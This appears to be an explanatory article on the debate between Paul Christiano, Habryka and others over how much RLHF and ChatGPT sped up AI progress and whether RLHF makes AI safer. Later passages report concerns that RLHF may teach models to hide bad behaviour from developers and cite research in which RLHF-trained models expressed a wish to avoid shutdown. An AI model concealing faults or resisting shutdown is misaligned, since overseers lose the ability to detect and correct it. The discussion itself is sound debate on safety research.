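Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of this. Christiano initially called the figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if someone assigned effects of that size to GPT-3, better chips, the existence of OpenAI and every other important event, the total would far exceed the variation in AI investment that needed explaining.

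He later noticed a flaw in this argument. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. Suppose that AI investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each worth $10 billion, could account for all of it, because

100 × 10² = 100².

They also turned out to mean different things by "investment". Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what large technology companies spend internally, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Another commenter thought these totals inflated. Christiano said he was probably happy to accept an increase of that proportion, and the two then compared how much time it might have cost:

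- Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.
- Habryka put the effect at about eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and because a race between two huge companies might have much larger consequences.

These estimates concern ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, or perhaps a few days in total. He placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not in the top ten. He admitted that the inputs were wild guesses, though the arithmetic is consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is about three days.

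The two men disagreed less about the size of the effect than their first comments suggest. Habryka's remaining worry, which was harder to measure in weeks, was that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the laboratories that had been leading, and that AI would be harder to regulate with both companies committed to it. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation because it would burden their smaller competitors more.

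Christiano also came to see the acceleration somewhat less favorably. In a footnote he later added to the essay, he wrote that causing a public awakening like the one after ChatGPT to happen a week earlier did no major harm and might even be good. By October 2023 he guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT, considered only as acceleration, had done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure. He still thought the harm was smaller than it looked, because ChatGPT had led governments to begin preparing for advanced AI and because delayed progress tends to catch up. He estimated that if the world slowed AI development by a year, faster progress later would undo half to two thirds of the delay.

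### Was it worth doing early?

Another commenter argued that safety researchers working on RLHF had either achieved nothing, because other people would have built it anyway, or done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal even if it is inevitable, as with most work in science and engineering. He added that one would still have to weigh any bad effects of the research against the good ones. He had aimed to build RLHF before it mattered commercially, so that safety researchers could start on whatever had to come next.

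Christiano conceded that researchers got less out of that head start than he had expected. He had thought that debate and splitting tasks into parts would start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but the models needed to be roughly a hundred times larger. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not go well with GPT-3. He said the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that suit smaller models. His account is consistent with OpenAI's book summaries, which were still far worse than people's on average, even from a model with 175 billion parameters.

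Christiano thought the best argument for actual harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place, which he considered separate from RLHF. Amodei's testimony makes the two hard to separate. If the safety team wanted bigger models so that it had something worth applying RLHF to, then the RLHF program is partly responsible for whatever harm came from scaling. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own work on both, but not the work of the colleagues who trained GPT-2 and GPT-3.

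Critics also doubted that RLHF makes AI systems safer. They argued that it might teach models to hide bad behavior, so that developers see a well-behaved system and stop looking for the cause. Christiano agreed that RLHF trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad, and that some bad behavior looks fine. But he thought developers without RLHF would cover up the same symptoms with cruder methods. He also expected RLHF to help researchers produce and study realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

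Critics also objected that RLHF pushes a model toward acting like an agent with goals, while a model that only predicts text stays closer to describing the world as it is. Some commenters cited research by Anthropic in which models trained with RLHF produced answers expressing a desire to avoid being shut down. Others replied that large models without RLHF had shown much the same tendency. Christiano suspected that the difference in risk between equally useful models was small, and thought that only experiments could settle the question.

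Christiano accepted the general point behind many of these criticisms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that getting AI to do what people want is part of what makes it usable, so progress on it adds to every other harm AI can cause. For example, an authoritarian government with reliable AI systems could do without the cooperation of many of its citizens. On this view, a safety technique that works will usually be commercially valuable, so ChatGPT's revenue is not evidence that RLHF's developers were motivated by money. Habryka's argument does not depend on that motive, since people can cause harm with a method they built to prevent it.

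A good motive is equally poor evidence that the method worked. Christiano wrote in the essay that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He most wanted to see work such as training AI systems to answer correctly when human overseers cannot easily judge the answers and no other feedback exists. By contrast, OpenAI's customers mostly asked for things that a person could check by reading the reply.
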